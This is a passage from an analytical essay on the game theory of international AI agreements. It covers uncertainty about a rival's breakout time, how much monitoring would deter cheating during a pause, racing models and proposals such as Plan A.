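| Unreleased models | That they exist and how they scored in tests | What they can do outside tests |
| Copied weights | Whether it has stolen any | How well it could improve a stolen model |
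| Automated research | How much faster its work has become | Whether the gains will keep growing |

A state's starting position is mostly private information, but how much work remains is mostly uncertain to both the state and its rival. This shared uncertainty is probably the larger of the two if nobody has built the banned system. In that case, a government that opened all its laboratories still could not tell its rival when it would succeed.

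If B only has to match a system that A has already built, A knows how much work the last stage of development took and B knows what resources it has. Calculating B's breakout time requires both pieces of information. Neither state has much reason to share what it knows, because A would help B catch up and B would expose its hidden chips.

### Who gains by seeming fast or slow

Before an agreement, B benefits from seeming fast, because its rival should be willing to offer more to a state that gives up more by stopping. Once the two states start to discuss inspections, B benefits from seeming slow, because a rival that fears a quick breakout will want to inspect more. A state that intends to cheat also wants to seem slow, so that inspectors come less often.

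A state that leads in AI also has conflicting incentives. It may exaggerate its lead to persuade others not to compete, or hide it so that they do not steal its models or attack its data centres. DeepSeek could gain customers by advertising how few chips it had used, and if it owned banned chips, it had reason to hide them.

Some people gain by exaggerating how fast a rival is advancing. Rendall and colleagues describe a widespread American belief that a race with China is already under way, though they judge that China does not yet seem bent on one. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches human abilities. Companies that want subsidies or lighter regulation can use the belief in a race whether or not it is true.

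A state can only hide what it knows, but it can do so by pretending not to know it. For example, a government could avoid questions about how many chips it has by truthfully saying that nobody can predict AI progress.

### Whether AI makes rivals disagree about their strength

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI will make states more likely to disagree about the balance of power. Nobody can count AI the way they count aircraft or missiles, and the available tests are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its computer systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

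Poor tests explain uncertainty better than they explain disagreement. On Harsanyi's view, two rational governments that see the same poor test results should reach the same vague estimate. They will disagree only if one knows something the other doesn't, or if they interpret the same evidence differently.

The hidden cyberattack is an example of one government knowing more than another. The attacker knows that its chances have improved but cannot prove this without helping the victim repair the damage. Japan had the same problem with its war plan in 1904. The blog post *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that interpretations also differ, because soldiers, intelligence analysts, scientists and politicians think about uncertainty differently even within one government. It offers no data, but METR's programming tasks show how this could happen. An official who trusted the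 automatic tests would judge the same model very differently from one who trusted the human reviewers.

Greater disagreement about who would win need not make war more likely, since a bargaining range remains if the expected losses from fighting are large enough. A war between the United States and China could become nuclear, and the losses would then outweigh even a very large disagreement. The danger is greater if one government believes that AI could find the other's submarines and missile launchers and so limit that government's losses. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon doubts AI could do this, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent system. They also accept that AI might help to monitor agreements, and that espionage might quickly wipe out any lead.

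Their claim is therefore most convincing for a crisis in which one side has unreleased systems or secret access to the other's networks, and less convincing as a reason to expect nuclear powers to fight.

### Races between rivals who know different things

Several formal models describe how information affects the risks that rivals take when they race to build a dangerous technology. Most of the others build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in a journal in 2016). In that model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between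 them.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because its AI is less safe in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams with e equal to 1.

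| Size of μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | None | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 4 | None | 8 per cent | 23 per cent |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that knows it is weak gambles on low safety, and a team that doesn't know it is weak has less reason to. When both capabilities are public, the leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose without losing the race. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

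Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge if the teams are less hostile. With e at one half and μ at 1, the risk is 42 per cent when both teams' capabilities are public and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues defended the idea that an organisation might not know its own AI capability. They argued that organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know much more about which methods work, but the argument still applies to systems well beyond today's.

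Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the best score always wins. They add a measure of decisiveness, meaning how reliably a lead in performance brings victory. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 99 per cent if it is 10. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

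In their model, information about a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk of disaster. In a race with decisiveness 10, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is about 42 per cent if neither state knows its capability. If both learn that they are equal, each cuts its safety to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If they learn that they are as far apart as possible, the stronger state has enough of a lead to be careful and the risk falls to about 18 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races.

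They suggest that a race is more decisive when the new technology refines an existing one. If AI progress comes mainly from enlarging existing systems, the exception may apply, and two states that learned they were level could become more reckless. If progress depends on unpredictable breakthroughs, openness is safer.

A state may also race against a rival that is not really competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that uncertainty about German progress was one reason the Manhattan Project put speed before safety. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to look into the bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

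They also doubt that bargaining over shares of a prize describes an AI race well, because the winner might suddenly gain a great deal of power. That is a fair objection to treating the prize as 100 dollars on a table. But an agreement could still divide what AI produces, and a state that sees a 50 percent chance of disaster would gain a lot from one. Neither their model nor that of Armstrong and colleagues includes such agreements.

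*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) deals with a different kind of ignorance, doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In its model, certainty about what superintelligence requires might encourage a confident leader to race, while doubt leaves neither country sure of victory.

### Progress that shows only after a delay

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms can slow down together without a government forcing them to. Their paper dates from September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow development of the most advanced systems. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, there is a constant danger of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Keeping exactly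 level with safety, which they call pacing, carries no risk.

They then assume that a firm's new capability becomes visible only after a fixed delay, when the firm releases it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards. The threat to race in response therefore deters less as the delay grows.

An example with invented numbers shows how much delay the firms can tolerate. Racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 60 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 40 per cent. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits by 30 per cent a year.

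| Yearly rate of disaster while ahead of safety | Longest delay at which the firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10 per cent | None |
| 12 per cent | 6 months |
| 15 per cent | 15 months |
| 20 per cent | Almost 3 years |
| 30 per cent or more | Any length |

A firm that could hide its progress for a year would undermine pacing if the disaster rate were 12 per cent, but not if it were 15 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their internal progress, which would shorten the time it stays hidden.

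In this model each firm knows how fast it and its rival could go and is unsure only of what its rival has done recently, so the result concerns hidden conduct rather than uncertain breakout times. The model also assumes that an unreleased AI model cannot cause a disaster, which is hard to accept after the attack on Hugging Face. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, also studies rivals who learn late that the other has stopped, but there a firm that has stopped cannot start again.

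### Hidden intentions

A government may worry more about what a rival will do with powerful AI than about how soon the rival will have it. Patell and Guest model this problem as a game between state A, which is about to gain a decisive advantage, and state B, which could attack first. A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. B most wants to be left in peace, but would rather attack than be dominated by an aggressive A.

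Suppose B would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination. B should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. If B were certain that A would gain the advantage, a 60 per cent chance that A is aggressive would be more than enough for B to attack. But B may also be unsure whether such an advantage is possible and whether A would be the one to get it. If it gives each of these an even chance, the chance of domination is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15 per cent, and B does not attack.

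Patell and Guest therefore think that reassurance is easier when the rival is uncertain. In the example, A only has to keep B's estimate below 20 per cent. Clear proof that a decisive advantage was possible would raise the estimate from 15 to 30 per cent and start a war, even if B learned nothing new about A's intentions.

If A is restrained, it has trouble proving it, because an aggressive A would copy almost anything a restrained A did. Spending money to show goodwill does not help, since an aggressive A would gain even more by avoiding an attack. A promise works only if breaking it would hurt A at least as much as domination would benefit an aggressive A, and a state that dominated the world could probably escape most penalties. In Patell and Guest's game, an aggressive A declines to copy a restrained one only if it would rather fight at once than hold back and risk its rival catching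 up.

Intentions are not entirely private information either, because a state cannot be sure what it will want later. Leaders change, and gaining great power may change what they want. Today's American government, for example, cannot be sure how a later one would use a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Even if A were honest and fully transparent, it could tell B only what it intends now.

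A's intentions would matter less if B could be sure that A would never have AI capable of dominating its rivals. Patell and Guest point out that B would have to be sure both that the AI systems it knew about could not do this and that A had no others. Ruling out unknown systems might require B to track large numbers of chips inside the United States.

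## Whether uncertainty about AI breakout time alone undoes an agreement

Governments cannot measure exactly how fast a rival could break out of an AI agreement, but that uncertainty alone may not prevent an agreement from lasting. The argument that it does has four premises.

1. Neither government knows how quickly the other could break out.
2. An agreement lasts only if each government expects to discover a breach in time and would then respond.
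3. Because nobody knows the breakout time, monitoring must be good enough for the shortest time possible.
4. Monitoring that good costs more than the agreement is worth.

If all four claims were true, an agreement would fail even between governments that hid nothing from each other. It is hard to dispute that breakout times are uncertain, since nobody has built the systems that an agreement would ban. The other three claims depend on what monitoring costs, how much a government gains by cheating and how it behaves when it does not know the odds. Gan's model of a pause in frontier AI assigns numbers to the cost of monitoring and the gain from cheating.

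### What each country gains and loses

In the model, a leader and a follower each choose whether to pause or to advance in secret. The payoffs are the same for both.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 20 per cent | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 10 per cent | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40 per cent | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20 per cent | 0.6 |

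Gan calculates these payoffs by assuming that surviving is worth 1 to a country and controlling the technology is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally unless one gets ahead. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with half the control, so its payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. If both race, that chance is 60 per cent and the payoff is 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.

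Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whether or not the other does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other holds back, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore race and get 1.0. If an agreement held, each would get 1.5 more, 0.9 from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money saved.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control, so the model's dates are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last.

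### How much monitoring is enough

In the model, monitoring detects cheating at a constant rate of m per month. A country that cheats goes undetected for the whole response window of w months with probability e^(−mw), and its payoff is then 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both countries race, which gives the cheating country a payoff of 1.0.

Compared with complying, a cheat therefore gains 0.7 if it escapes and loses 1.5 if it doesn't. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of escape falls to 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. This requires

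m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w = 0.383 / w.

The number 0.383 measures how tempting it is to break out. In the example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up and Gan assumes that the leader can restart at once, so the window is also 12 months. Deterrence then requires a detection rate of 0.0319 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to notice a breach and would catch only about one breach in three within the window.

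Monitoring that makes m discoveries a month costs each country 27m. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so the highest rate either will accept is 1.5/27 = 0.0556 discoveries a month. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which is the critical window. If the real window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

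Even with a long window and enough monitoring, the two countries may race. If each expects the other to cheat, each does better by cheating too. Monitoring makes it possible for both to comply, but each must also expect the other to comply.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

A pause stops the development of better models, but not the construction of data centres. In the example, computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. A follower that starts to cheat later has the same gap to close but more chips, so it needs less time to catch up.

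| Month of the pause | Follower's window, in months | Monitoring needed | Payoff to each country after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring, even though the leader's lead is the same as on the first day. They reach this point earlier if the leader needs time to restart: in month 14.8 if it needs one month, in month 10.9 if it needs two, and in roughly month 7 if it needs three, as in the earlier example.

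Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan estimates that if the countries also promised each other equal safety research and verified it, a pause would be about a third less risky, and therefore more valuable, which would extend cooperation to month 25.5.

The result also depends on how a successful breakout is defined. In the model, overtaking the leader's frozen system counts as a decisive gain. But in the same example, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that achievement mattered, the follower would have little reason to break out.

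### When neither country knows how fast the follower is

In the model, both countries know these windows exactly, and Gan leaves uncertain capabilities to future work. The cases that follow extend the model and are not results from the paper. They use the same payoffs and costs and keep the leader's window at 12 months, but the follower's window is equally likely to be 6 or 18 months.

Suppose first that neither country knows which. The follower can only weigh its average chance of escape, so deterrence requires

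½ × (e^(−6m) + e^(−18m)) ≤ 1.5/2.2.

At the original rate of 0.0319 discoveries a month, inspectors would catch 17 per cent of breaches within 6 months and 44 per cent within 18. The average is slightly below the 32 per cent they would catch in 12 months, because losing six months lowers the chance of detection more than gaining six raises it. Increasing the rate to 0.0336 brings the average back to 32 per cent. Each country then gets 1.59 instead of 1.64, so the agreement survives easily.

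Even much greater uncertainty would not undo the agreement by itself. If the window were equally likely to be 24 months or too short for anyone to respond in time, deterrence would require 0.042 discoveries a month, which both countries would still accept. If the 6-month and 18-month windows shrank at the same rate as the known window in the table, cooperation would end in about month 17 instead of month 18.9.

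Monitoring does not have to be good enough to catch the fastest possible breakout. A follower that doesn't know it is fast cannot take advantage of its speed, because it has to allow for the possibility that it is slow and will be caught.

### When only the follower knows

Suppose the follower knows whether its window is 6 or 18 months, while the leader knows only that the two are equally likely. Deterring a follower with a 6-month window requires a discovery rate of 0.383/6 = 0.0638 per month. Achieving that rate would lower each country's payoff by 1.72, more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so neither will accept it.

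The leader could instead accept less monitoring and the risk that a fast follower will cheat. It would then get 2.5 before monitoring costs if the follower was slow, but only about 0.68 on average if it was fast. The leader also has to be deterred from cheating, which becomes harder when it suspects that its rival is cheating. Given both problems, the best available monitoring rate is about 0.038, and the leader signs only if it puts the chance of a fast follower below about one quarter. If nobody doubted that the leader would comply, it would sign even if it put that chance at almost one half.

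If the follower is equally likely to be fast or slow, the leader refuses the agreement. A slow follower would have kept it but cannot show that it is slow, much as the strong B in the earlier example could not show that it was strong.

| Who knows whether the follower's window is 6 or 18 months | Outcome | Average payoff to each country |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | Agreement | 1.59 |
| Both countries | Agreement only if it is 18 months | 1.32 |
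| Only the follower | No agreement | 1.00 |

Publishing the follower's window would be better than letting only the follower know it, but worse than neither country knowing it. If both learned that the window was only 6 months, they would know that no monitoring they could afford would deter a breach.

But shared ignorance may not last. The follower could learn its own speed by testing an unreleased model or checking how many chips it could secretly divert. With monitoring at 0.0336, a follower that found out it was fast would gain 0.30 by cheating. Before it checks, the information is worth half of that, 0.15, or a tenth of the agreement's value. A leader that knows this will wonder whether the follower has already checked.

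The agreement holds despite the follower's private knowledge only when the follower's shortest possible window is longer than the critical window. If a fast follower's window were 8 months instead of 6, deterring it would take 0.0479 discoveries a month. This would lower each country's payoff by 1.29 but leave it 0.21 better off than in a race, so the agreement would hold even though the leader never learned which type it faced.

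### Governments that plan for the worst

Uncertainty alone can still undo an agreement if governments prepare for the worst case without considering how likely it is. A leader that did this would demand 0.0638 discoveries a month even if the follower did not know its own speed. Neither country would pay for that, so the talks would fail even though neither was hiding anything. Nelson's account of arms control suggests that real negotiators often reason this way.

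This kind of caution is inconsistent because it assumes that only the leader plans for the worst. The leader's worst case is a follower that knows it can break out quickly and acts on it. But a follower that also planned for the worst would assume that its breakout would be slow and likely to be caught, and 0.0213 discoveries a month would be enough to deter it. Two cautious governments should therefore find an agreement easier to keep than two that weigh the probabilities, provided each knows that the other is cautious.

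A better reason to want more monitoring than deterrence requires is that a government might cheat even when cheating is against its interests, perhaps because it has miscalculated or lost control of one of its laboratories. At 0.0319 discoveries a month over a 12-month window, such a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. At the highest discovery rate either country will pay for, it would still succeed about half the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate either will pay for. This is a serious weakness, but knowing the follower's breakout time exactly would not remove it.

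### Proving that a breakout would be slow, or making it slow

When only the follower knows its window, a slow follower would gain 0.64 by proving that it is slow, because it would get an agreement worth 1.64 instead of a race worth 1.0. If proof were easy, silence would be a sign of speed, just as withholding information is a bad sign in other settings where disclosure is easy. But the follower would have to prove that it had no hidden chips, secret training methods or unreleased models. Showing inspectors everything it has would not prove this, and would tell the leader where to strike. If the harm from that exposure exceeds 0.64, the follower will stay silent.

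A fast follower cannot prove that it is slow, but it can slow itself down by putting some of its chips under the inspectors' control. The two countries could also pause earlier, so that a cheat would have further to go before its lead became dangerous. Lengthening the follower's shortest window from 6 to 8 months would be enough to make the agreement work, and the follower would not have to reveal any secrets. If the leader needs time to restart, keeping its engineers and data centres ready would help in the same way.

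A safety margin like this shrinks as computing power grows. If the 8-month window shrank at the rate in the example, it would fall below 6.89 months in four or five months. A limit on the total number of chips would last longer, because growth in computing power is the only thing that shrinks the window in the model. Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that a real pause would also have to slow the improvement of training methods, which a cap on the computing power used for training would not do.

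### When the countries are almost equal

An agreement can also be too expensive to monitor when both countries know exactly how fast the other is. The follower in the main example gets 81 per cent of its early progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as it catches up and has less to learn. A follower that relies on its own research does not have this problem. With the leader's computing power and the same six-month lag, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement is possible at the original cost of monitoring.

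The lead needed for a pause depends on the follower's computing power. Gan calculates that, if the follower copies nothing, the leader must be at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with the same computing power, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the American lead would be long enough for a pause if China had a quarter of America's computing power, but slightly too short if it had half.

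If the two countries are level, a secret advance puts the cheating country ahead immediately, so cooperation depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is equivalent to 12 months of progress at the start of the race, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If 6 months is enough, no agreement is possible. Halving the cost of monitoring would help by cutting the critical window to 3.45 months.

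Other models also predict races without any private information. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two countries choose between pausing and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level and value winning more than they fear a catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. When they fear catastrophe more, both pausing and both racing can be stable outcomes. Each country would then prefer that both paused, but will race if it expects the other to.

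Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a huge risk of catastrophe would not slow a race that has already started. Each country compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first. A catastrophe would ruin both countries in either case, so the harm cancels out and only the advantage of being first remains.

This reasoning assumes that one country's restraint does not make a catastrophe less likely. In Gan's model, one country's restraint lowers the risk from 40 per cent to 20 per cent. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries decide before the race begins and can both hold back if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The difference between the two results suggests that an agreement is easier to reach before the race begins.

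Tan also expects verification to slow a race during development but destabilize the final "breakout" stage, and proposes that the winner share its prize. In the example with a hidden fast follower, a rule that made a successful cheater give up a tenth of its control would reduce the value of cheating from 3.2 to 2.88. Deterring the fast follower would then require only 0.0376 discoveries a month. But a country that had won control by breaking the agreement would have little reason to obey the sharing rule.

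### Whether anyone would respond to a breach

In the model, a leader that catches the follower restarts because it values a race at 1.0 and waiting at 0.6. If the race were more dangerous, an agreement would be worth more to both countries, but the leader would have less reason to restart.

At first, a greater danger from racing helps the agreement. If the risk of catastrophe in a race were 50 per cent instead of 40, a race would be worth 0.7, and both countries would give up more to avoid it. The critical window would fall from 6.89 to 4.93 months, and they could deter even a fast follower that knew its own speed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument for the treaty it drafts. It acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through verification and impose costs on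 industry, but argues that racing is more dangerous.

If the risk rises above 53 per cent, a race is worth less than 0.6, and the leader would rather wait and hope than join it. A follower that knew this would not fear being caught, so no amount of monitoring could deter it. A risk this high makes an agreement very valuable, but it also removes the leader's threat to race, which was supposed to protect the agreement.

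Gan finds that the leader's threat to restart is not credible for the first 6.1 months when the model uses the much higher risks from the scenario it is based on, in which a race causes a catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. The threat becomes credible once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the two countries can then cooperate only until month 10.4.

### Responding with sabotage or an attack

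A leader unwilling to race could instead try to stop the follower. Some strategists expect rivals to deter each other with this threat, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that sought a monopoly on powerful AI would have to expect others to secretly disrupt its training runs or, if that failed, to damage its data centres.

A harsher response can make up for a shorter window. In the model, a follower that is caught and has to race gets 1.0. If sabotage left it with 0.7 instead, deterring a fast follower with a 6-month window would require 0.0547 discoveries a month, which is just feasible. If sabotage left it with nothing, 0.041 would be enough. Sabotage might also be quicker than restarting a research programme, which would lengthen the window.

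Sabotage is a credible threat only if the leader expects more from it than the 0.6 it would get by waiting, and this is doubtful if the follower might retaliate with force. The leader also has to know where the programme is. Large data centres are easy to find, but a government that was cheating would probably use chips its rival didn't know about. Once sabotage is a real possibility, governments also have a stronger reason not to tell inspectors where their chips are.

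A leader might also attack a follower that was keeping the agreement, as in Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive war. If sabotage is worth 0.9 to the leader, a working agreement 2.5 and being overtaken 0.6, the leader would strike without evidence only if it was at least 84 per cent sure that the follower was cheating. But if the leader thought that being overtaken would be a disaster worth −5, a suspicion of 21 per cent would be enough. The threat of attack is therefore safest when neither government believes that losing the race would be ruinous, because that belief makes a mistaken attack much more likely.

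Special chips could allow a milder response. Aarne and Petrie describe processors that would let a chip run only with a valid licence, so other countries could stop an offender's known chips without attacking anything. They warn, however, that a bloc that designed the processors for another bloc's chips could build in flaws that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways. The licences would also have no effect on hidden chips that lack these processors.

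### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an AI agreement is Plan A, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example could last, so Plan A would need a way to stop the window from shrinking.

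Plan A would make the growth in computing power reversible. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where neither could defend them against the other. If the agreement collapsed, each would destroy its own data centres as it left, and both would return to a smaller stock of chips that they had set aside. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, adds that rivals might hold switches to disable each other's data centres. If this worked, chips built during the pause would be of little use in an open breakout, and the leader's time to respond would not shrink as the pause went on.

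Hidden chips would still be a problem. The interview summary says that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up. The essay reports a colleague's estimate that a well-run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power. Its author estimates a chance of about 20 per cent that a secret project would overtake the agreement or come close enough to force a response.

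The essay also gives a 50 per cent chance that the agreement would break down or seriously weaken within its first ten years, and so treats political breakdown as a bigger danger than hidden cheating. These are personal judgements, and *Additional research for Plan A* says the team still has "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects. But the judgements come from people who have spent a year planning against such projects and had good reason to take them seriously.

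Plan A favours making AI research public so that each government can see what the other is doing. This would reduce private information about breakout time, but it would also help a secret project break out faster. The essay estimates that if almost all training methods were published, such a project would benefit from 38 per cent of the progress made under the agreement. Strict secrecy would cut this to 7 per cent, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about whether the systems were safe.

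A critical review, also called *AI 2040*, objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before the two countries start destroying data centres. It adds that a country might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for instance, might do so if it thought its economy depended less on AI chips than America's. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose better rules.

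The review's most important point is that there may be no clear sign of a breach. Radar can detect the launch of nuclear missiles, and both sides know this, but judging whether a rival has begun a dangerous breakout in AI might fall to a panel of experts who disagree. A government could then fail to respond to a real breach, or use a doubtful one as an excuse to leave the agreement. Neither can happen in Gan's model, because every discovery there is true and visible to both countries.
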